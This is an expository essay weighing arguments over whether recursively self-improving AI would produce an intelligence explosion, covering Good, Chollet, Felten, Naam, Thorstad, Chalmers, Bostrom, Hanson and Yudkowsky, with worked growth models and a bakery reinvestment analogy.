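# Diminishing Returns and Explosive Feedback in the Debate over Self-Improving AI

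## The claim, the objection and the terms needed to compare them

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical episode in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems help to design more capable AI systems, which then help to design still more capable ones, until capability rises far faster than human researchers could raise it alone. Recursive self-improvement is the underlying process, in which AI systems contribute to making more capable AI systems, whether the effect is strong or weak. Computer scientists, economists and philosophers have disagreed for decades about whether its gains would compound or fade. The answer matters for safety as well as economics. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper from the research group Forethought, points out that large jumps from one model to the next would remove society's chance to learn from the harmful effects of moderately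 powerful systems.

### Good's argument

The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

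Good's definition and his remark about design imply only that the first machine could design one better machine. An explosion needs this step to repeat, with the second machine designing a third and the third a fourth, and Good left that repetition implicit. He also didn't say how much better each machine would be than its designer, or how long each design would take. Suppose the second machine is 10 per cent better than the first, the third 5 per cent better than the second, and the fourth 2.5 per cent better than the third, with the gain halving each time. Every machine in the series designs a better one, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the first.

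Good's earlier version of the argument was more cautious. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), engineers build a machine with the latent intelligence of a "baby Newton", teach it how it works, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. An "explosive" development in science follows, meaning, according to a note, far faster than any science had developed before. This is a claim about speed and doesn't imply that anything becomes infinite. Good also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, which would leave machines useful for retrieving information and translating languages but uninspired by the standards of gifted people. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists. An editor's addition to the essay suggested that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very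 long time to make headway.

### The objection, and what it leaves open

A general form of the editor's worry became the standard reply to Good. Researchers find the easy discoveries first, so each later advance takes more effort, and a machine that took over the research would face the same rising difficulty. A 2018 post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) applied this reply to the word "unquestionably", suggesting that exponential improvements in the designer of a machine might bring only linear improvements in the design. *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), an essay by an AI researcher, goes further and models a self-improving AI whose successive discoveries matter less and less, until its progress stagnates.

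Solid evidence supports the premise. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever-growing research effort.

But the premise concerns output per unit of effort, while Good's claim concerns what happens when the output itself supplies the effort. Both can be true. Even if each researcher achieves less every year, progress may speed up if the supply of effective researchers grows fast enough, and in Good's scenario the research itself enlarges that supply. However, a machine that can build better machines does not guarantee faster progress if each improvement takes much more effort than the last. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, therefore treat the feedback and the diminishing returns as opposing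 forces whose relative strength has to be estimated. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called the disputed quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much better a mind gets when it uses its abilities to improve minds.

Some critics do include the feedback. The CITP post assumes that a machine's rate of improvement rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence, and correctly concludes that intelligence then grows barely faster than linearly. That conclusion depends on how severe the post assumes diminishing returns to be. Milder diminishing returns, with the same feedback, can give the opposite result.

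### A bakery that reinvests its profits

For example, a bakery might earn £100,000 a year in profit, all of which its owner spends on improvements such as better ovens, less waste and shorter delivery routes. Each round of improvement raises annual profit by 10 per cent. The first round costs £100,000, which takes a year to earn. Each later round costs 5 per cent more than the one before, because the owner makes the cheapest improvements first.

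The *marginal return* is the extra output from one more unit of effort, and it diminishes when each further unit adds less than the last. For example, if an extra percentage point of profit costs £10,000 in the first round and about £16,300 by the eleventh, the marginal return per pound has fallen by almost two-fifths.

The choice of unit causes a good deal of confusion. Ten per cent of a large bakery's profit is more money than ten per cent of a small one's, so this bakery's return rises when measured in pounds gained per pound spent. People who say that research is getting harder usually mean that it takes more and more effort to sustain the same percentage rate of improvement.

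The *level* of profit is the bakery's annual profit, and the *growth rate* is the percentage by which that level rises in a year. After ten rounds, the level is about £259,000 in every version of the story, but the growth rate depends on where the money for improvements comes from.

Suppose first that the owner spends a fixed £100,000 a year however well the bakery does, and takes the rest home. The eleventh round costs about £163,000 and so takes more than nineteen months, which slows growth from 10 per cent a year to about 6. The stock objection is based on this case, and it is right when effort is fixed.

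Now suppose the owner reinvests all the profit. The eleventh round still costs £163,000, but the bakery now earns £259,000 a year and pays for it in seven and a half months. Growth has risen to about 16 per cent a year, although the ovens and delivery routes are the same and the marginal return has fallen exactly as before. Growth is faster because reinvestment creates a *feedback loop*, in which a system's output becomes an input to its later output.

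Reinvesting profits does not always speed up growth. If each round costs 15 per cent more than the last, the eleventh costs about £405,000 and takes nearly nineteen months, even if all profits are reinvested. By then, growth has slowed to a little over 6 per cent a year. If each round costs exactly 10 per cent more, costs and profits rise at the same rate and every round takes a year.

*Elasticity* puts these comparisons on one scale. It is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one per cent change in another, while other inputs stay fixed. When costs rise 5 per cent for every 10 per cent rise in profit, the elasticity of cost to profit is about a half; in the steeper case it is about one and a half. The owner's spending also has an elasticity to profit, which is one if the owner always reinvests the same share. Reinvesting half the profit instead of all of it makes every round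 take twice as long, but the rounds still get shorter in the same proportion, because spending still rises by the same percentage as profit. If spending rose by only 3 per cent for each 10 per cent rise in profit, while costs rose by 5, the rounds would get longer. The share of profit reinvested therefore affects how long each round takes, but the elasticities determine whether the rounds get shorter. Economists write the corresponding numbers for research as λ (lambda), for the response of discovery to effort, and β (beta), for the speed at which discovery gets harder.

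### Three shapes of growth

People arguing about explosive growth often confuse kinds of growth that look alike at first. Each column below starts at 100 and initially grows at 8 per cent per period, with continuous compounding in the columns where growth compounds.

| Period | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 116 | 117 | 119 |
| 4 | 132 | 138 | 147 |
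| 6 | 148 | 162 | 192 |
| 8 | 164 | 190 | 278 |
| 10 | 180 | 223 | 500 |
| Growth rate at period 10 | 4.4% | 8% | 40% |

Linear growth adds the same amount every period, so its growth rate falls as the total gets larger. Exponential growth adds the same percentage every period. In hyperbolic growth the percentage rises with the level; in the table's hyperbolic column, the growth rate doubles whenever the quantity doubles. After two periods the three are hard to tell apart, which is one reason early data settle so little. Two periods after the table ends, the hyperbolic column would reach 2,500. Half a period later the formula gives infinity, a finite-time singularity, so the model must fail before then.

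Exponential growth can be slow or fast. The CITP post gives the example of a savings account at 1 per cent interest, which takes about seventy years to double. Computing power, at the 60 per cent a year that the post cites, doubled about every eighteen months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a real-world example of hyperbolic growth, citing the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 finding that over very long stretches of history the growth rate of the human population was roughly proportional to its size.

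The bakery whose costs rise 5 per cent a round is one of the hyperbolic cases. The bakery whose costs rise 15 per cent a round grows faster than linearly but slower than exponentially. Its profit rises by more pounds each year than the year before, but by a smaller percentage. Someone who looked only at the pounds would call that acceleration, but in the debate over AI the word normally means a rising growth rate. Many apparent disagreements come from mixing up the two meanings.

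### From bakeries to AI research

In AI research, the closest equivalent to the bakery's profit is *algorithmic efficiency*, the inverse of the *training compute* (the processing used to produce a model) needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches the same capability with half the training compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. As a simple measure of progress, Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match the text-prediction score of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

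*Experimental compute* is the processing that researchers use for trial runs to test ideas. It can far exceed the compute used to train the released model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. *Inference compute* is the processing needed to run a finished model, including when the model itself does research.

The feedback loop runs through inference compute. If AI systems can do research, a more efficient system lets the same chips run more copies, so a gain in efficiency also increases research labour, much as higher profit increased the owner's budget. This is the standard approach in recent economic models. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* observes that, strictly speaking, it describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence, because it counts more workers of the same ability. The paper regards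 the result as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors smarter.

The analogy is imperfect because the owner could spend profit on whatever the bakery lacked most, whereas a better algorithm supplies more AI labour. It does not build chips for experiments, and it replaces human judgement only so far as the AI has judgement of its own. Where those inputs are scarce and AI labour cannot replace them, more AI labour may add little, and the loop weakens even though every system in it keeps improving. Cunningham and colleagues' main correction to Good is that an explosion may not follow, either because ideas get harder to find or because some part of the loop becomes a bottleneck.

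The dispute is therefore about whether the growth rate of capability would keep rising or settle back if AI systems came to do much of the work of AI research. Someone can answer that without predicting when, or whether, AI will do this work. Cunningham and colleagues keep these questions separate by distinguishing research that AI *can* do, as well as human researchers and at equal cost, from research that companies have handed over to it. Regulation or slow adoption could keep people in the work long after machines were able to do it.

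The condition is already partly met. Researchers used AI in 2016 to find better optimisation methods for training neural networks and in 2022 to find a more efficient way to multiply matrices. By 2026 AI systems were writing code for new AI systems and running experiments to improve them. OpenAI reported that July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months. People still did much of the research, so the feedback loop still depended partly on them.

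## The critics' case that diminishing returns prevent an explosion

Critics of the intelligence explosion agree that AI research gets harder as it advances. Some apply this to the human scientists who would have to build the first machine able to do AI research. Others assume such a machine exists and can improve itself, and conclude that its progress would still fade. The first argument leaves out the feedback loop of self-improvement, and the second needs evidence for how steeply the difficulty rises.

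### Complexity that grows with understanding

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *MIT Technology Review*. They were replying to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected machine intelligence to surpass human comprehension around 2045. Kurzweil relied on his "law of accelerating returns", which holds that information technologies improve exponentially. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Allen and Greaves argued that human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware, and that this software has to come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating brains, or from building an equivalent from scratch. They thought the understanding unlikely to arrive by 2045, because neuroscience had barely begun to acquire it.

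They called this obstacle the "complexity brake". *Existential risk from AI*, a set of reading notes, quotes their argument that researchers who go deeper into a natural system need "more and more specialized knowledge" and have to keep extending their theories in more complex ways. Breakthroughs also arrive irregularly, and some force scientists to reopen questions they thought they had settled.

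Allen and Greaves were asking when people would build the first human-level machine, so their argument doesn't address what happens once such machines join the research. The complexity brake is an objection to Good only if complexity rises faster than the research capacity the machines supply. Allen and Greaves didn't claim this, and one of their concessions counts against it. In a paragraph that The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) reproduces, they accept that the growth in complexity will one day end, because the brain is a finite set of neurons.

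Kurzweil's reply, which the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) sets beside the original, relied on that finiteness. He argued that the genome holds only tens of millions of bytes of design information for the brain, so the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections must consist largely of repeated patterns. He also noted that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain does similar things. He has turned out to be right on that point, since developers produced today's code-writing systems by training large networks on data, without the prior science of cognition that Allen and Greaves thought necessary.

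Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has trained language models such as Tülu 3, applies the brake argument to AI development itself, without the premise about neuroscience. He first did so in April 2025 in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a reply to *AI 2027*. That scenario, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, has AI eventually making AI research a hundred times faster. Lambert developed the idea in 2026 in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. He accepts that AI systems already help to build their successors. For a runaway, he says, they would have to keep improving themselves without outside help, each round would have to bring a larger gain than the last, and the process could not lose efficiency along the way. He expects friction to prevent all three conditions from being met, and progress to look "more linear than exponential" in retrospect.

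Lambert's frictions come from his experience of building models. AI agents are good at lowering a single number, such as a model's error on test data, but a leading model has to do well on many measures at once. He estimates that the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance accounts for over 90 per cent of the difficulty of *post-training*, the tuning that follows the main training run. Each extra agent also helps less. A researcher gains a great deal from three or four agents, and some people can use thirty or forty, but few could think up tasks for three hundred every day. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar solutions, so agents working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. In the bakery example, this corresponds to a low λ. Finally, people decide which projects get computing power, though Lambert doesn't consider this a large friction by itself.

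Lambert does address reinvestment, but his argument needs a premise about how large the losses are and how long they last. A loop that loses part of every gain can still speed up if the remainder is big enough, and he doesn't estimate the losses. His point about directing hundreds of agents also depends on a person doing the directing. He expects AI managers to hit the same limit "soon enough" but gives little argument for this. In a comment on the 2025 post, a reader who thinks a rapid explosion is likely challenged him on this, noting that *AI 2027* credits automated coding with only a fivefold speed-up (the reader's own guess was threefold) and reserves the larger multiples for systems that outdo people at all of AI research, including the messy parts. On that reading, the two sides disagree about when, and whether, such systems will arrive.

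Lambert's historical evidence is thinner. He recalls intense excitement between 2017 and 2022 about "AutoML", software that searched for better model designs. It never changed his job, he says, though he expects language models to do more. He also quotes a Wikipedia summary of Allen's view that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900 and have declined since.

### Exponential effort and linear science

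The AI researcher François Chollet argues in *The Singularity is not coming* that exponential growth in resources is just enough to keep scientific progress linear. By his figures, the world's population of scientists doubled about every 50 years between 1500 and 1900, then grew about tenfold every 50 years during the twentieth century. The computing power available to them also rose exponentially. He rejects patent counts as a measure of progress because they reflect how many people work in a field, not how fast it advances. In his judgement, physics advanced no further between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940, despite the growth in resources.

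The argument's weak point is how it measures progress. Chollet had no scale for it in 2012 and appealed to a "general impression", although he later added a note citing a 2018 article by P. Collison and M. Nielsen as data. He did offer a model of why the pattern should hold, simulating a field with 100 possible discoveries. Each discovery had a random impact and a random amount of required effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers entered the field one at a time with 100 points of effort, and each took the remaining discoveries that gave the most impact within that limit. On average over 100 runs, the first researcher collected 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246.

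Chollet calls this an exponential decline, but the three figures don't fit one. In an exponential decline, each researcher would achieve the same fraction of what the previous one did. Here the second achieves 39 per cent of what the first did, and the third 79 per cent of what the second did. The running totals of 801, 1,111 and 1,357 follow the square root of the number of researchers to within about 2 per cent. That is a gentler decline, in which four times as many researchers have twice the impact.

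The difference matters because Chollet uses the exponential version in his model of a self-improving AI. The model includes reinvestment, since every discovery shortens the time the AI needs for the next, but the impact of successive discoveries shrinks by a constant factor. If each discovery has four-fifths the impact of the one before, for example, the combined impact of all the discoveries the AI will ever make is only five times that of the first. Chollet ties the AI's speed to the running total of impact, so the speed levels off while the discoveries keep shrinking, and the rate of progress falls towards zero.

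The result is different with the square-root decline from Chollet's own simulation. Suppose the AI's research effort rises in proportion to the total impact of its discoveries. When that total has doubled, the AI puts in effort twice as fast, but each unit of effort yields half as much, so progress continues at a constant absolute speed. There is still no explosion, which supports Chollet's wider case, but the AI doesn't stagnate until the discoveries run out.

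Chollet acknowledges that the stagnation he predicts depends on assumptions about the supply of discoveries and computing power. If the supply of discoveries were infinite, he writes, progress would be proportional to effort. Even with a finite supply, the AI could improve exponentially at first if enough big discoveries remained. New fields might keep opening up, but he assumes that they too are finite in number and shrink in importance. He also allows that an AI supplied with exponentially growing computing power could make linear progress, or better if the supply grew fast enough. He would therefore need to show that the pool of discoveries about AI is nearly exhausted by the time machines reach human level. If the pool ran out only far above that level, the machines could far surpass human intelligence before they slowed.

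Chollet returned to the subject in November 2017 with *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. Florent Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes it at length and disagrees with much of it. Chollet argues that intelligence is always specific to a situation, so general intelligence doesn't exist, but his claims about growth don't depend on that view. He also argues that civilisation is already a self-improving system. People build tools, notation and institutions, use them to solve problems, and use the solutions to build better tools. This has gone on for millennia, and by his account problem-solving ability has risen only linearly.

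He attributes this to bottlenecks. In the AI Podcast interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he calls recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" but says that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. Yudkowsky disagreed with the essay, but in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) he granted that its questions about self-improvement are also relevant to rapid capability gains in general.

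The civilisation argument is a serious attempt to deal with reinvestment because it rests on the record of a real feedback loop. Crivello answers that this loop did accelerate. World population and output per person barely moved for most of history and then shot upwards. Kremer's finding that population growth was long roughly proportional to population supports him, but the later record supports him less. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) uses population to warn against projecting such curves. Population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model extrapolated the trend to an infinite population by 2026. In 2019, however, the United Nations projected that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. On this measure, civilisation's loop produced a long acceleration followed by a slowdown, which matches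 neither Chollet's straight line nor an unending explosion.

It is also unclear how far civilisation resembles a company running AI researchers. Chollet observes that none of the billions of human brains has designed an intelligence greater than itself, and infers that a superhuman AI couldn't either. Crivello replies that the owners of such an AI could run a million copies of it, which nobody can do with a brilliant scientist. Copying doesn't remove every bottleneck, but it does remove the shortage of skilled people, which Crivello thinks holds most AI companies back. Chollet's argument rules out an explosion only if there is a bottleneck that no number of AI researchers could widen.

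### Critics who put the feedback into an equation

Ed Felten, the computer scientist who wrote the CITP post, took his evidence from chess. Chess players use the Elo rating, a scale on which a player rated 100 points above an opponent should win 64 per cent of the time. The ratings of chess programs rose in a remarkably straight line for more than thirty years, even though computing capacity and the performance of the algorithms both improved exponentially. Felten asked what would follow if designing machines were like playing chess. With I standing for a machine's intelligence, his assumption about its rate of improvement is:

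dI/dt = k log I

Here k is a constant. Because I appears on both sides, a more intelligent machine improves itself faster, but only slightly. When I rises from 100 to 10,000, its logarithm doubles, so a machine a hundred times as intelligent gains intelligence only twice as fast in absolute terms, and its percentage growth rate falls to a fiftieth of what it was.

Over a long time T, the solution grows like T log T, as Felten says. One can check this by substituting I = T log T into the equation, with k = 1. The left side becomes log T + 1 and the right side log T + log log T, and their ratio approaches one as T increases.

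Chess can't settle whether the logarithm belongs in the equation. Better chess programs don't design faster computers, so the rating record shows how playing strength responds to outside inputs, with no feedback loop. Felten then has to extend the relationship from playing chess to designing machines. He says "We can't know for sure" and bases his judgement on complexity theory, the study of how much more of a goal extra computing resources can achieve. The logarithm is also an unusually severe choice, because it grows more slowly than any positive power of I, even the tenth root. The curve's shape also depends on the scale used for I. On the Elo scale, equal steps represent equal multiples of the odds of winning.

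Felten had argued the day before that a growth rate can't become infinite, and he took this to rule out faster-than-exponential growth. But it only rules out such growth continuing forever, since the rate could still rise for some years before something stopped it. That leaves Felten's claim that the burden is on proponents to explain why machine design would not behave like chess.

Ramez Naam, a science-fiction writer who also taught at Singularity University, made a similar argument with a different rule for difficulty in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* (2014). He assumed that the work of designing a mind rises with the square of the intelligence aimed at. Suppose a human team with a combined intelligence of 1 builds an AI with an intelligence of 2. The AI can solve a problem twice as hard as the team could in the same time, but because difficulty rises with the square, its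 successor is only √2 times as intelligent as itself, a gain of about 40 per cent. That successor has 1.41 times its designer's brainpower, so the mind it designs is only 19 per cent more intelligent than itself. The gains keep shrinking, and intelligence levels off at twice that of the first AI.

Naam's plateau comes partly from the way he counts the work. In his version, each machine has to do the entire design again. Suppose instead that it inherits what its predecessors worked out and supplies only the difference. The human team raised the design from 1 to 2, which on the squared scale is 4 − 1 = 3 units of work. An AI with twice the brainpower supplies 6 units in the same time, which takes the total from 4 to 10, the square of 3.16. The two versions compare as follows:

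| Machine | Each design starts afresh (Naam) | Each design builds on earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| First AI | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Second | 2.83 | 3.16 |
| Third | 3.36 | 4.41 |
| Fourth | 3.67 | 5.72 |
| Fifth | 3.83 | 7.06 |
| Long run | Levels off at 4 | Gains about 1.5 per machine |

When work carries over, the plateau disappears, but there is still no take-off. Intelligence rises by a roughly constant amount each time, so the percentage gain falls from 58 per cent for the second machine to 23 per cent for the fifth. The square-root decline in Chollet's simulation leads to the same steady growth, because in both cases the total effort rises with the square of the result. Naam's plateau therefore depends on his method of counting, but his conclusion that a take-off requires difficulty to rise linearly, or very close to it, does not.

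Naam's text changed in the same way. Gwern quotes an earlier wording in which the AI could design a successor "only 70% as intelligent as itself", so each machine would have been worse than the last. Both versions used the same exponent and differed only in how they counted the result. In a follow-up post, "Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye", Naam allowed that difficulty might rise with the square, the cube, or exponentially.

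Naam took the square relationship from computational chemistry. Exact simulation of molecules is intractable beyond a few electrons, and even the fastest approximate methods require work that grows with the square of the system's size. Chemists have trillions of times more computing power per dollar than they had in the 1950s and still find the problem hard. But N in chemistry is the size of the simulated system, while in Naam's analogy it is the intelligence of the machine being designed. He introduces the step with "by analogy, if" and offers no measurement of how the difficulty of designing intelligence rises. His argument, like Felten's, needs that evidence.

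Naam also cited Intel, which used tens of thousands of people and, by his guess, millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then helped to design the next generation. Processors' doubling time in power stayed roughly constant, and no take-off followed. Keeping that pace took far more people and money, because the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, according to the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, whose figure Thorstad cites. Better chips automated part of the design work, but people still did the rest, so Intel's record is good evidence about feedback loops that are only partly automated. It would imply the same outcome for AI research only if AI systems replaced researchers as incompletely as chips replaced chip designers.

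### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad argues against what he calls the singularity hypothesis, the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds the human level by several orders of magnitude. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he disputes the growth rate.

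Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the remaining fish are deeper and shrewder than those caught first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991 rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Thorstad denies that AI systems doing research would escape the pattern. They might cope better than people with a growing body of knowledge, which is one cause of the decline, but he calls fishing-out "a feature of problems, not agents". Even a slight decline in productivity becomes large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

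Thorstad states the limits of this argument more carefully than many who repeat it. He says in a footnote that diminishing research productivity is a claim about how much machine intelligence a fixed research input produces, not about how much input AI systems will supply. The fishing argument by itself therefore doesn't address reinvestment. The drug and crop figures don't address it either, because new drugs and better wheat don't do research. Thorstad would need to add that the supply of AI research labour can't grow fast enough to outpace the decline, and in his remaining arguments he tries to support something close to that.

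One of the critics' arguments concerns bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the remaining tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Lambert cites this rule, known as Amdahl's law. It is a strong argument against unlimited acceleration, but a much weaker one for the claim that progress would level off near its present pace, because research running at ten times its former speed would still be an enormous change.

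Another argument is that extra computing power seems to add little intelligence. Thorstad cites work by Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and modelling underground oil reservoirs. In each case computing power rose exponentially while performance rose linearly, which extends Felten's chess example to very different tasks. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If intelligence lags this far behind hardware, exponential growth in intelligence would require faster-than-exponential growth in hardware. Thorstad challenges anyone who thinks these are poor measures of intelligence to produce a better one that shows exponential gains. The objection has some force, though, because the loop depends on how well a system does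 AI research, and its accuracy in forecasting weather may be a poor guide to that.

Thorstad also disputes the philosopher David Chalmers's argument that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers cited how much more Alan Turing achieved than an average person would have. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, and can't show that the proportion would hold through many later rounds of improvement.

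Thorstad argues that sustained hyper-fast growth is an extraordinary claim whose defenders haven't met the burden of proof, so one should give it a low probability. He doesn't conclude that an explosion is impossible. His conclusion depends heavily on the size of the growth. A burst that multiplied the pace of AI progress several times over and then ran into bottlenecks would fall well short of the singularity hypothesis, and he sets aside weaker economic claims as contentious but deserving "serious consideration". He also acknowledges that Tom Davidson and David Roodman, whose models he counts among the arguments for the hypothesis, had already built diminishing research productivity into their equations.

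## The proponents' case that reinvested intelligence compounds

Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, but he did not say how much better each machine would be than the last. Later proponents first assumed a value for this improvement, then wrote it into an equation, and eventually tried to estimate it from the history of evolution, computer chips and chess.

### A premise and a ratio

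In his 2010 paper *The Singularity*, Chalmers called his premise the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If people can build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build one 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and the gains compound. The twenty-fifth machine would be nearly eleven times as intelligent as the people who built the first.

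Chalmers saw several ways the premise might fail. Intelligence may have an upper limit, or greater intelligence may not bring greater skill at design. Returns may also diminish, so that each generation's gain is half the one before and the total stays small.

Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems, assumes that returns do not diminish. His example of Turing, which Thorstad criticised, is too weak to justify that assumption. The thesis also ignores how long each design takes. If each machine took twice as long to design as the one before, intelligence would still rise by 10 per cent a generation, but progress per year would shrink.

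The philosopher Nick Bostrom put time into the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, gives his equation as:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort people or machines put into making a system smarter, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. Bostrom distinguished three speeds of takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence. A slow takeoff would last decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

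The equation fits every view in the debate, which limits its value as evidence for any of them. Suppose a machine supplies all the effort, in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear, as in Naam's example when each machine builds on earlier work. Felten's logarithmic equation implies that recalcitrance rises almost as fast as intelligence. For the percentage growth rate to keep rising, recalcitrance would have to fall as the machine improved, or effort would have to grow faster than intelligence. Bostrom gave no unit of intelligence for measuring effort or recalcitrance.

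Bostrom gave reasons to expect low recalcitrance, but a participant in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion found them weak. They relied mainly on "overhangs", stocks of computing hardware or written content that a new system could suddenly exploit. The participant thought developers had probably used up both already, and noted that each could give a boost only once. The participant added that fast hardware growth would help any software project, not just AI. On this reading, Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff depends on a huge rise in optimisation power. The point about overhangs is sound, because a machine that gains access to ten times as much hardware gets one jump, and whether it then keeps accelerating depends on what it can do with the extra intelligence.

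### Hanson's dissent

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had already argued with Yudkowsky about what kind of evidence could settle such questions. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts from their exchange in late 2008. They used "foom" to describe an AI improving its own capabilities very quickly.

Hanson noted that people use tools to improve other tools, and that sometimes a set of tools improves together especially fast. He said these bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and he counted no more than three in human history that had a large and lasting effect on world economic growth. He then described an imaginary firm, UberTool, that planned to improve its own tools in private until it could dominate most industries, and asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance.

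The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers would be unusually good at improving the tools people use to improve computers. In 1968 Engelbart's team gave the first public demonstration of a computer mouse, and also showed hypertext, email and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. The tools didn't seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson thought this was because an effective tool requires thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

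Yudkowsky answered that AI would differ in "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own work. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the term, and he didn't see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools. Engelbart's record shows that a feedback loop can be too weak to matter. It is less informative about a loop in which the tools do the thinking, because a mouse speeds up only a small part of an engineer's work.

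Hanson thought growth could accelerate enormously. He favoured the "outside view", which means forecasting from the record of similar past events instead of from the details of the current case. He listed four earlier transitions to faster growth: animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He used their timing and size to predict another, after which the world economy would double in a week to a month, compared with roughly fifteen years now. He expected this growth to spread across a whole economy, driven by software copies of scanned human brains, so he disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about whether a single project could race ahead of everyone else.

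Yudkowsky complained that everyone who takes the outside view chooses a different set of precedents. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, while another commentator chose past beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which had come true. Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could know the next doubling time as precisely as Hanson claimed. He was right that four transitions are a small basis for so narrow a forecast, but much of his own evidence comes from one evolutionary lineage.

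### Looking for the size of the return

In 2013 Yudkowsky, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out his position at length and used a nuclear reactor to explain what he thought people should estimate. The physicist Enrico Fermi ran a pile of uranium and graphite in Chicago in December 1942. Its key number was k, the average number of new neutrons that result from one neutron's fissions. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Fermi's pile reached 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerge late, when the products of fission break down. If k had reached 1.0006 without counting the late neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. An explosion therefore depends on how soon each round produces results, as well as on how large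 those results are. For an AI, rewriting its own software might produce results quickly, while building a chip factory would take years.

Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1 because each extra unit of thinking achieves much less than the last. His example is an AI that invests work w in itself and gets back only the logarithm of w, which it then adds to its budget. If w is 1,000, the first return is about 6.908, the next is about 6.915, and later returns are almost the same. In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1 and AI raises the growth rate of the whole economy, much as Hanson expected. In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and the returns come fast.

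Yudkowsky expected an intelligence explosion, mainly because of human evolution. The step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years, and the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans took about 1.8 million. If brains became much harder to improve as they got better, the later step should have taken far longer. Hominid brains also grew over this period, which suggests that extra thinking was valuable. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so if extra thinking had been worth little, a mutation that let the brain do the same work on less energy would have led to smaller brains.

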